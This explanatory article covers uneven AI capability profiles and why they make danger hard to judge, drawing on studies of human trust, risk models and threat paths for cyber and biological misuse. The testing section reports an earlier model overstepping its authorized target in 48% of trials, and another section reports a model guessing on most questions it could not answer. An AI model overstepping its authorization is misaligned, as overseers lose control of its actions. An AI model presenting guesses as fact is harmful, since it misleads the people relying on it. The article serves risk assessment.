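# Uneven AI abilities and the difficulty of judging how dangerous a system is

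## What it means for an AI system's abilities to be uneven

The best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software, search the web and operate a computer. Developers and outside testers measure these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. The results are often more uneven than a person's would be. A model may outdo specialists at a hard task and then fail at one that most adults find easy. Researchers call this jaggedness, and it makes it harder to judge how dangerous a system is.

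A system has a jagged capability profile when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs markedly from the human pattern. A peak is a task or ability at which the system is far above its own average, and a gap is one at which it is far below. Its floor is its level on the weakest of the abilities considered. Suppose a system scores 95, 70, 70, 65 and 25 on five skills, on a scale where the typical adult gets 50 in each. Its average is 65, the first skill is a peak, the last is a gap, and the floor is 25. A second system that scores 65 on all five has the same average and a much higher floor, but no peak. If some harmful act requires only the first skill, at a level of 90, then only the first system can help with it, even though the two systems have the same average.

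In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out that people are uneven too, since nobody is equally good at everything. They therefore compare a model with the typical results of a group of people. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses fall in the same places as the group's. A model that beats people by the same margin at every task also counts as smooth. Jaggedness measures how much a system's mix of skills differs from ours, not how powerful the system is, so smoothness is no sign of safety.

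A calculator is also superhuman at one thing and useless at most others. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who tests new models as they appear, raised this comparison in April 2025 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He answered that AI models already handle a wide range of intellectual work, including tasks nobody specifically trained them for, but are unreliable enough that finding out where they work often takes human expertise. This seems right, and it shows why an AI model's abilities are harder to judge than those of a calculator, whose limits everyone knows.

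### How the idea developed

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, before it had its present name. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been refining sight and movement for a very long time, so people do both without effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard to us without being intrinsically hard. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict what will be easy or hard for a machine. The objection has some merit, because tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, attract little comment.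 It still leaves a more modest conclusion, that how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a computer.

Moravec was comparing different kinds of machine problem, but by 2020 the same contrast had appeared within a single program, OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that readers who tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from articles by people succeeded about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65%, against an average of 57% among college applicants. Yet its arithmetic got worse as the numbers grew. After seeing some worked examples, it added two-digit numbers without error, but it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right. It could hardly ever spell a word backwards. These failures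 are now in the past, but they are still instructive because a person who can carry a one in a two-digit sum can, with patience, add numbers of any length.

The current vocabulary dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in a study of management consultants working with AI. The frontier separates tasks that AI can do from tasks that it cannot, and it did not match people's sense of which tasks were difficult. *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026) credits Mollick, one of those colleagues, with the term "jagged frontier". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, popularised a related phrase, "jagged intelligence", in 2024.

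### Unevenness in late 2026

AI systems are now very capable at what they do best. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discovered in work with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Volunteers ran several independent checkers on it, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

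Two weeks later, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The result shows that a space can match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) calls the conjecture "the last great problem of geometric topology". OpenAI gave two proofs. One has a Lean version, and the other builds on methods that Morrison helped develop.

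Against these results stands a failing that most people would think elementary, which is not admitting ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts factual questions on a broad range of topics to each leading model, and counts how often the model guesses when it does not know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions that it could not answer correctly. The same model came second of all those tested in factual knowledge, and second in the firm's overall index. (The model behind the topology result is an internal one, so the two findings do not describe one system's profile. The contrast between Astra's knowledge and its guessing does.)

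A model can also improve on average while getting worse at a particular task. GPT-6.2 Sol, Astra's cheaper counterpart, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the overall index but 14 points lower on one question-answering test in the firm's separate coding index. Its score on that test fell because the model left out key facts more often.

After extended use of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. From a single prompt, and apparently without any public instructions to draw on, Fable turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console with six games. In Mollick's view, the remaining jaggedness concerned taste and judgement and was "no longer about simple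 errors or hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact).

In the main example, Mollick asked Fable for a fun and engaging version of a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched and built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick's checks found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also interpreted the poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick complained. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or the original instructions.

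Mollick's remark about hallucinations and the 59% figure seem to conflict, but they can both be right. Mollick was describing a different company's model, on projects that an experienced user supervised, and in the Auden project Fable ran fact-checking agents over its own work. Artificial Analysis was measuring unaided answers to factual questions. Simple errors have become rare in some settings, but a casual user who asks a leading model an obscure question may still get a fluent but made-up answer.

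### Why skill at one task may not predict skill at the next

People constantly judge one another's abilities from small samples. Someone who can answer college physics questions can presumably do elementary mathematics, but may or may not know anything about Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, which studies how people apply the same habit to AI. They asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. Across nearly 19,000 such judgements, most pairs of questions led to no revision, but when people did revise their estimates, they did so in consistent and predictable ways. The models' actual performance did not always match these inferences. When the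 stakes were high, people who had seen a few answers became overconfident about the largest models of the day. Those models are long superseded, but the habit is a trait of the people judging them.

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly but can do nothing else. The other does arithmetic equally well and can also do multivariable calculus, yet fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user of the first model who sticks to arithmetic.

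Their concern is misplaced trust, but the same case can also mislead someone who is judging danger. If a harmful project needs only multivariable calculus, an examiner who starts with the easier subject will see the model fail repeatedly, stop testing, and wrongly pass it as harmless. Stopping there would be sound practice with a human candidate. If the project needs both subjects, an examiner who tests only the advanced one will overrate the danger, because the model would get stuck on the easier one.

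Real systems show this unevenness. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising three chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might not have managed, but most often filled it with invalid positions. A novice would at least have checked that the endgames worked. The researchers attribute such failures largely to what is missing from training data, and they expect newer models to fix this one. They argue more broadly that human intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". The ordinary inference may still hold for a given pair of tasks, but anyone judging how dangerous a system is has to check it.

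### Ability, tendency and harm

A system can fail at a task it is capable of doing. Its capabilities are what it can do when someone gets its best performance out of it, while its propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. The harm that results depends on both, as well as on who is using the system, what they want, and what defences are in place.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of Astra's first version, reports measurements of both capability and propensity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that measures capability. To measure propensity, OpenAI gave it difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether it went beyond the target it was authorized to act on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48% of the time when running without its usual safeguards; Astra never did. This result is reassuring about the risk that a system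 will overstep its instructions, but much less so about the risk that a criminal will write them. Neither result measures harm, because neither accounts for how well anyone has protected the computers under attack.

Some of the gaps described above may be habits rather than inabilities. Artificial Analysis defines its 59% figure as a tendency to guess, which does not show that Astra is unable to hold back. Fable made a more engaging website once Mollick asked for one. If a weakness is only a habit, a better instruction may remove it, so nobody should rely on it as a safeguard. Summary scores can hide this distinction. The version of its overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October combines knowledge and restraint in one number, with 10% of the weight on accuracy on the factual questions and another 5% on avoiding false answers.

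People disagree about what a peak in an AI system's abilities implies about danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, who holds that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to any task where success can be definitely tested, including improving AI itself. Yudkowsky compares the result to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that could make it so. Williams takes that possibility seriously but also considers that such skill may not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

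Forecasters had not expected this peak in ability. Experienced forecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute had put the chance at 10% that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year. This is only one case, and a surprise in mathematics hurts nobody. The question for safety is whether people who judge a system by its average scores or everyday use also misjudge its most hazardous abilities, and whether they underestimate or overestimate the danger.

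## Why everyday use gives a misleading impression

People can misjudge an AI system even on work they know well. The best-known evidence comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), the study that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier". In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic assignments with or without GPT-4, the most capable AI model then available. They had good reason to try because supervisors heard who had finished in the top fifth, and the bottom 5% lost a credit towards their annual bonus.

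Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then assigned them at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short set of videos and documents on how to write prompts for it.

About half of the consultants, 385 people, did 18 tasks to invent a new shoe and plan its launch, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at such work. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders scored their work 5.68 out of 10 with GPT-4 alone and 5.86 with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, compared with 4.38 for consultants without AI.

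The other 373 advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. Notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer a spreadsheet seemed to give. The researchers deliberately adjusted the case until anyone who simply pasted the instructions and documents into GPT-4 would get the wrong conclusion.

| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting overview |
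|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the answer (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Correctness was 19 percentage points lower in the two AI groups combined than in the unaided group. (The abstract says that AI users were "19% less likely" to be right, but the relative drop is about 23%.) The consultants who had studied prompting did worst, but this is weak evidence that a little training leads to overconfidence, because the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

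The coherence scores are more worrying. The graders did not know the right answer and judged only how clear, persuasive and well argued each recommendation was. Even among consultants who got the case wrong, those with AI scored roughly one and a half points higher than those without. A manager who judged the analysis by how well it was argued would have been most impressed by the group that made the most mistakes.

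Most of these consultants could have solved the case without AI, so many of those who used it seem not to have realised that the task was beyond its abilities. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failure to over-reliance on the AI's output rather than ignorance of the task. But the experiment included only one task beyond the AI's abilities, which the researchers designed to defeat a model that is now long out of date. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary work exceeds an AI's abilities, and the experiment did not measure any hazardous ability. It also shows only people trusting the system too much, not too little.

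### How people generalise from a few answers

Nobody can try a system on everything, so people see a few answers and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa and colleagues surveyed people making such guesses, using questions from 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. They use the term "human generalization function" for the way a person who has seen a model's answer to one question forms a belief about whether it will get another right. The researchers trained a small language model on the early responses to find pairs of questions that would change people's minds, and later used it to estimate how people would react to pairs they had not seen.

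People were more likely to revise their beliefs about a model after a wrong answer (an estimated probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32). In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on what people expected of the model in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change those expectations.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their real performance. A model scores higher when people are confident where it is right and doubtful where it is wrong, and doubt counts for more when errors are more serious. For a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 came first, with 0.569. For a user who required 99% confidence, it came last, with 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca came first, with 0.392. I would not rely much on the ranking,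 because the gap between those last two scores is small and the scores use estimated beliefs instead of the decisions of people with something at stake. The individual failures are easier to interpret. For example, one model calculated an economic quantity correctly, which raised people's confidence that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong.

People's impressions of an assistant also carry over from one kind of work to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers had fixed its accuracy on each task in advance. Each extra ten points in a person's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with three to four extra points in their estimate at the start of the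 next. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require.

Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to judge a system afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because someone who knows nothing about a system may reasonably guess that if it is good at one task, it will be good at others. The problem is keeping that guess despite evidence against it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier experiment, found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they had seen otherwise.

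People seem to base their expectations of AI on themselves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment, on choices rather than abilities, in which participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Two opposite mistakes

If people expect an AI to find the same things hard as they do, a failure at something easy will look like proof of incompetence, and a success at something hard will look like proof of general brilliance. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested both predictions in *Human Learning about AI*, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. A version of ChatGPT that is now old got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but the problems that people found hard were no harder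 for ChatGPT than the others.

The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when a separate group predicted another person's results. Seeing ChatGPT fail lowered the first group's expectations more if the problem was easy for people, and seeing it succeed raised them more if the problem was hard.

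In a follow-up experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, trusting an AI because of an impressive success led people to make worse decisions. People scored 78% on an easy set of problems and 23% on a hard set, while the AI scored 66% on both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants made 60 practice decisions, saw the result of each, and then settled on a policy. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for everything, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box". The share who found the best policy was 55% with the chatbot and 73% with the black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a striking number of participants had still not learned the pattern after 60 tries.

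Outside the laboratory, people have also dismissed a system because of a silly failure. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current and expecting parents real exchanges in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. Someone who asks which car seat to buy gets no help from advice on where to install one or advice on baby food, but only the baby food answer seems absurd. The drop in confidence in the chatbot was 80% larger among parents who saw the stranger errors, and 39% of them asked for a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were highly useful, and the absurd errors were no better evidence against it than the reasonable ones.

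A more recent experiment found less of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids did not differ significantly according to whether the tool had failed on the simplest diagrams (23 cents) or the most complex ones (25 cents). A survey question about how useful people expected AI to be did show a small effect of the kind the researchers had predicted.

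Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if the pattern is easy to learn. That would fit their design, in which the errors all fell at one end of a simple scale and people bid on the same sort of task that they had just watched. Judging danger is harder because the judge has usually never seen the system try to do the thing in question, so they have to generalise, and people make mistakes when they do.

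The two mistakes have different consequences there. Suppose someone asks a leading model an obscure question and catches it making up the answer. They may decide that such a system could never help anyone break into a computer network, although the one skill reveals very little about the other, and so a real hazard goes unnoticed. Someone impressed by Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis may instead assume that the same system could run a long practical project, with equipment to buy and setbacks to deal with. That is more likely to exaggerate the danger, though it could also lead them to trust AI with a safety check that it does badly. (How far a system's gaps really limit the harm depends on what the harm requires.)

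### Why errors can feel common when average quality is high

Even a user with none of these habits can form the wrong impression, because a system's overall quality is a poor guide to how well it does any one task. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains why in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

Picture every task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct answer, which is a number, and the answers trace a random, jittery path along the line. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but a small step can still change the answer noticeably. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random. Between two known points it makes the best estimate it can, by drawing a straight line from one to the other. If the known points are at a and b, then for a task at x between them:

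expected squared error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it is a quarter of the gap's length. The average error over the gap is a sixth of its length.

Users cannot see where the known points are. They must decide whether to rely on the system from a rough idea of its overall quality, based on benchmarks or word of mouth. Gans compares them to people crossing a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is not. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate no more than 6 metres, they are right to stay off the bridge, even though its 5-metre average looks safe. This is the inspection paradox. A randomly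 chosen task is more likely to land in a large gap than in a small one because large gaps take up more room.

When the known points fall at random, the effect is stronger than on the bridge. The gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, which doubles the expected error. If λ is the density of known points, the expected error is 1/(3λ), but someone reasoning from the average gap would get 1/(6λ). A user who cannot see the gaps should rely on the system only if they can tolerate an error of at least 1/(3λ).

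A better model makes smaller errors, but the contrast between its strong and weak areas stays the same. In the same way, doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones.

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. In the model, the known points fall without regard to what people ask. Developers have good reason to improve their systems most where demand is greatest, and if they do, users will run into fewer gaps than Gans predicts. And a benchmark whose questions resembled users' tasks would give the same error rate that users experience. Gans acknowledges that the two rates differ when the benchmark draws too heavily on areas that the system covers well.

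The model's more useful case for judging danger is a user who can see where the gaps are. This user relies on the system only where it is accurate, and so always gains something from it. At the point where a user who cannot see the gaps would gain nothing on average, the informed user still gets about a third of the benefit of a flawless system, by Gans's formula. A criminal who has found out what a system does well is in much the same position. A system could therefore already be valuable to a few people who have learned its strengths while most people reasonably consider it too unreliable to use. Gans also shows that such learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways, which slows down both criminals and anyone trying to find the dangerous strengths before they do.

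### Why ordinary users rarely see the hazardous abilities

Most people use AI for things that have little to do with serious harm. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026), the most common uses of ChatGPT are practical guidance, writing and looking for information. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 4.2% of messages are about computer programming. Someone who asks for recipes and help with emails will learn almost nothing about whether the system can find a flaw in a bank's software.

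Figures like these miss much technical work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers accounts that individuals manage themselves. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and warns that it probably understates technical use as a result. So the people who see AI at its strongest in programming are often using a different product from everyone else.

Casual users may not be using the best model either. In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people might assume. When asked how recent its knowledge was, it gave a date two years earlier. Willison was responding to Andrej Karpathy, who had observed that the voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best paid coding model could spend an hour competently reorganising a large program. People who had used only one of the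 two would disagree about what AI can do, even if they all described their experience accurately. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted that February, said that 90% or more of ChatGPT users do not pay for it.

Even paying users often use little of what a system can do. Many current models can work through a problem at length before they answer, which OpenAI calls reasoning. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares users on the same paid plan and finds that a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much reasoning as the median user, while the average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much. Among active users of ChatGPT's business version, 14% had never used reasoning.

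OpenAI calls the gap between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang", and says countries and companies should close it by using AI more, a conclusion in which it has an obvious commercial interest. Evans is more sceptical and reads the gap as a sign that OpenAI has not found a product that most people need. Both readings are compatible with the claim that typical use falls well short of what the systems can do. The amount of reasoning is only a proxy, as OpenAI says, and it measures how people use AI rather than what they believe about it. Still, people who have never used a system's strongest mode are unlikely to have an accurate idea of its limits.

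People may put in little effort even when they have a reason to do well. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people worked on logic questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. Participants could earn extra money for judging their own performance accurately, yet most of those with ChatGPT rarely prompted it more than once per question. One attempt per question is a poor test of what a system can do, so specialists who test for dangerous abilities work hard to draw out a system's best performance, a process known as elicitation.

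Finally, developers train their public models to refuse requests for help with serious crimes. A user who asks about something dangerous will probably get a refusal, and a model that could have given expert help may refuse in the same words as one that could not have helped.

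## Naming the harm and the abilities it needs

An assessor has to name a harm before judging how dangerous an AI system is. Suppose a system is very good at finding flaws in software but cannot keep to a plan for more than a day. A bank with outdated computers should worry about it, but someone who fears that AI will seize power on its own has less reason to. To connect abilities to a harm, an assessor writes down a threat path, the sequence of steps by which a system's use or behaviour would lead to that harm. The path determines whether the system's strongest, average or weakest ability matters most.

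*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, Knight First Amendment Institute) describes an attacker who tries to get into a large company by tricking an employee with a personalized email. The attacker searches social media for people who have posted personal details, writes each of them a convincing message, and uses the passwords they give away. Most of these tasks have innocent uses, and a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the tasks. Someone who tested the model on each task separately, without considering how they could be combined, might see only ordinary office skills.

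AI developers' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that capabilities are "only the source of risk", and that analyzing capabilities alone often misses who would attack, whom they would target and how. In its policy, Meta goes further than most developers by considering whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat scenario. Still, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that Meta describe the steps of each scenario more precisely.

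### How to write a threat path

Murray and colleagues break the risk from deliberate misuse into four numbers:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They estimate each number first without AI and then with it, and the difference is what AI adds. Even if a system didn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed, it could still double the harm by letting the same people try twice as often.

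The chance of success usually needs the most detail. Murray and colleagues start from the harm and work backwards through what would have to happen first, much as engineers do when they draw a fault tree for a nuclear plant. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that such a tree has AND and OR branches. A thief may need a password AND a way to move the money, but can get the password by guessing it OR by tricking its owner. If a system is bad at guessing passwords, the thief can still use it to trick the owner. But the theft fails if the thief cannot move the money even with the system's help.

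Analysts are often unsure which kind of branch a skill belongs to. They may think a skill is essential because they haven't thought of a substitute, or think a route is easy because they haven't listed every skill it requires.

The number of steps also affects the risk estimate. Smaller steps are easier to match with tests, but Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed path will miss some real-world routes that an expert would allow for when judging a whole stage. The researchers also leave out steps that an attacker could skip. If an assessor added five unnecessary steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the estimated chance of the whole attack succeeding would fall by about 40%, even though the actual risk would be the same.

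### When one strong ability is enough

Some paths to harm have only one hard step, and the other steps are easy or someone else can do them. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that the best performance matters most when a single success is enough, and gives the example of a scientific problem that one correct proof would settle. The same applies to an attacker who needs one flaw in a piece of software and can check whether it works.

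A short calculation shows how much an average can hide here. Suppose an assessor scores a system on 20 abilities, in human standard deviations. This unit reflects how much people differ: about 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above the human average, and about 2% score more than two. Suppose also that the system's scores are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around the system's own mean. The highest of 20 such scores lies, on average, 1.87 of the system's own standard deviations above that mean:

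expected peak = mean + 1.87 × spread

The lowest score lies the same distance below. (The spread is essentially what the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues measures.) Here are two systems with the same mean:

| | Fairly even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected highest ability | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Expected lowest ability | −0.4 | −2.3 |
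| Chance that one given ability is above 2 | 0.1% | 16% |
| Chance that one given ability is above 0 | 84% | 63% |

Roughly one person in 13 would match the even system's best ability, but only about one in 2,000 would match the uneven system's, a difference that the systems' averages don't show.

A system's best ability may be harmless, such as writing sonnets, so the last two rows concern a single ability that the assessor picked in advance because a threat path requires it. The uneven system is far more likely to have that ability if the path requires rare skill, but less likely if it requires only what a typical person can do. Unevenness therefore makes a system more dangerous for some harms and less dangerous for others, even before anyone considers how the steps combine.

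These assumptions are generous, and real systems do not meet them. Abilities tend to rise together. If the 20 abilities fell into five tight groups, such as several kinds of programming, the uneven system would have only five independent chances of a high score, and its expected peak would drop from 3.3 to 2.2. An assessor who divided the same system's work into 100 independent abilities would expect a peak of 4.3. Developers also choose what to train for, so peaks do not fall at random, and a bell curve may be a poor guide to extreme scores. The calculation shows how an average can mislead, but it cannot be used to estimate any real system's peak.

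Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that one ability is enough to make a system dangerous. For example, an expert who wanted to develop a new biological weapon would only need a model to be good at biology. The article makes the same case for large cyberattacks and for non-experts who want to build a dirty bomb, and compares a narrow but dangerous system to a toddler with a gun. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the rest.

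The best reply is that knowledge, unlike a gun, is not a finished weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill learned by doing. This greatly weakens the dirty bomb example, since a non-expert would still have to get hold of radioactive material. It weakens the biological example less, because the attacker there is already an expert who may have the practical skill, and one ability is enough if it is the only thing the attacker lacks.

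### When every step has to succeed

Other harms require a long sequence of steps, and a failure at any of them stops the whole attempt. Suppose a path has five steps, and a system succeeds 95% of the time at four of them but only 20% of the time at the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.16

If a person who succeeds 90% of the time takes over the weak step, the chance rises to 73%.

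The system's average success rate across the five steps is 80%. A perfectly even system with the same average would succeed 80% of the time at each step, and the comparison between the two is revealing:

| | AI does all five steps | A person does one step, at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven system (95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 20%) | 16% | 73% |
| Even system (80% at every step) | 33% | 37% |

The uneven system is half as likely to succeed as the even one when working alone, but twice as likely with one person's help. So unevenness can make a system either safer or more dangerous, even when the harm, the steps and the average are all fixed.

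How much the system adds also depends on what the person could have done without it. A group that succeeded 90% of the time at every step would complete the path 59% of the time with no AI at all, so the system would improve its chances only modestly. A group that managed the weak step at 90% but the other four at 40% would succeed about 2% of the time alone, and 73% of the time with the system. (Only trials with real people can show which case is closer to the truth.)

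Steps are rarely independent, and Jackson and colleagues criticise risk models that treat them as if they were. In a cyberattack, later steps can succeed only if the earlier ones have. This changes the example little, because no sequence can succeed more often than its weakest step. The uneven system working alone can therefore succeed at most 20% of the time, however the steps depend on one another. With the person's help, the five failure rates add up to 30%, so at least 70% of attempts must succeed.

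A bigger problem is that the 95% comes from tests, which usually give the system a clean starting point. In a real attempt, each step starts from whatever the last one produced, including any mistakes, so the true success rate may be lower than the measured one. It may also be higher if the attacker can retry a failed step or find a way round it.

Handing work back and forth between a person and a machine has costs too. Coey describes the ideal case with what economists call an O-ring model, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Overall output is the product of how well each task goes, and each task goes to whoever does it better:

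best output = product over all tasks of max(human skill, AI skill)

This works only if people can separate the tasks with little effort. Coey notes that some messy jobs come in bundles, and that there is less to gain when a bundle mixes tasks AI does well with tasks it does badly. Suppose the attacker in the example cannot separate the weak step from an adjacent one, so has to do both, and succeeds at the adjacent step 40% of the time. The chance of completing the path then falls from 73% to 31%.

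The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about ordinary work in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Most jobs are more than a collection of separate tasks, because the worker has to understand how the tasks relate and adapt when something changes. The same is true of a complicated crime, so a model that passes a test of every step may still fail to carry out the whole crime unless a competent person coordinates the steps.

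### Whether to judge a system by its worst performance

Coey argues that judging a very uneven system by what it does worst is close to the opposite of caution, because its worst performance is a lagging indicator. By the time the system's weakest ability matches a person's, its other abilities will be far beyond human level.

In the earlier calculation, the uneven system's mean would have to rise to 2.8 human standard deviations above the human average before the weakest of its 20 abilities reached that average. Its best ability would then be at about 5.6, beyond almost anyone alive. A regulator who waited for the system to stop making silly mistakes would have missed any harm that depended on that one ability.

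Morris and colleagues instead treat a system's weakest abilities as an early sign of danger. They argue that dangerous peaks in ability become more likely as the weakest abilities improve, and that planning a biological attack or a complex cyberattack takes reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge together. They also think a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much impact on society, however good it is at mathematics.

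Both arguments can be right, because they suit different harms. In the five-step example, suppose an update improves only the weak step, from 20% to 60%. The system's average rises from 80% to 88%, and its strongest abilities stay the same. Yet its chance of completing the path alone triples, from 16% to 49%. Anyone watching only for improvements in the strongest abilities would miss this. But when a harm takes one rare skill, anyone who waits for the weakest abilities to improve will respond too late.

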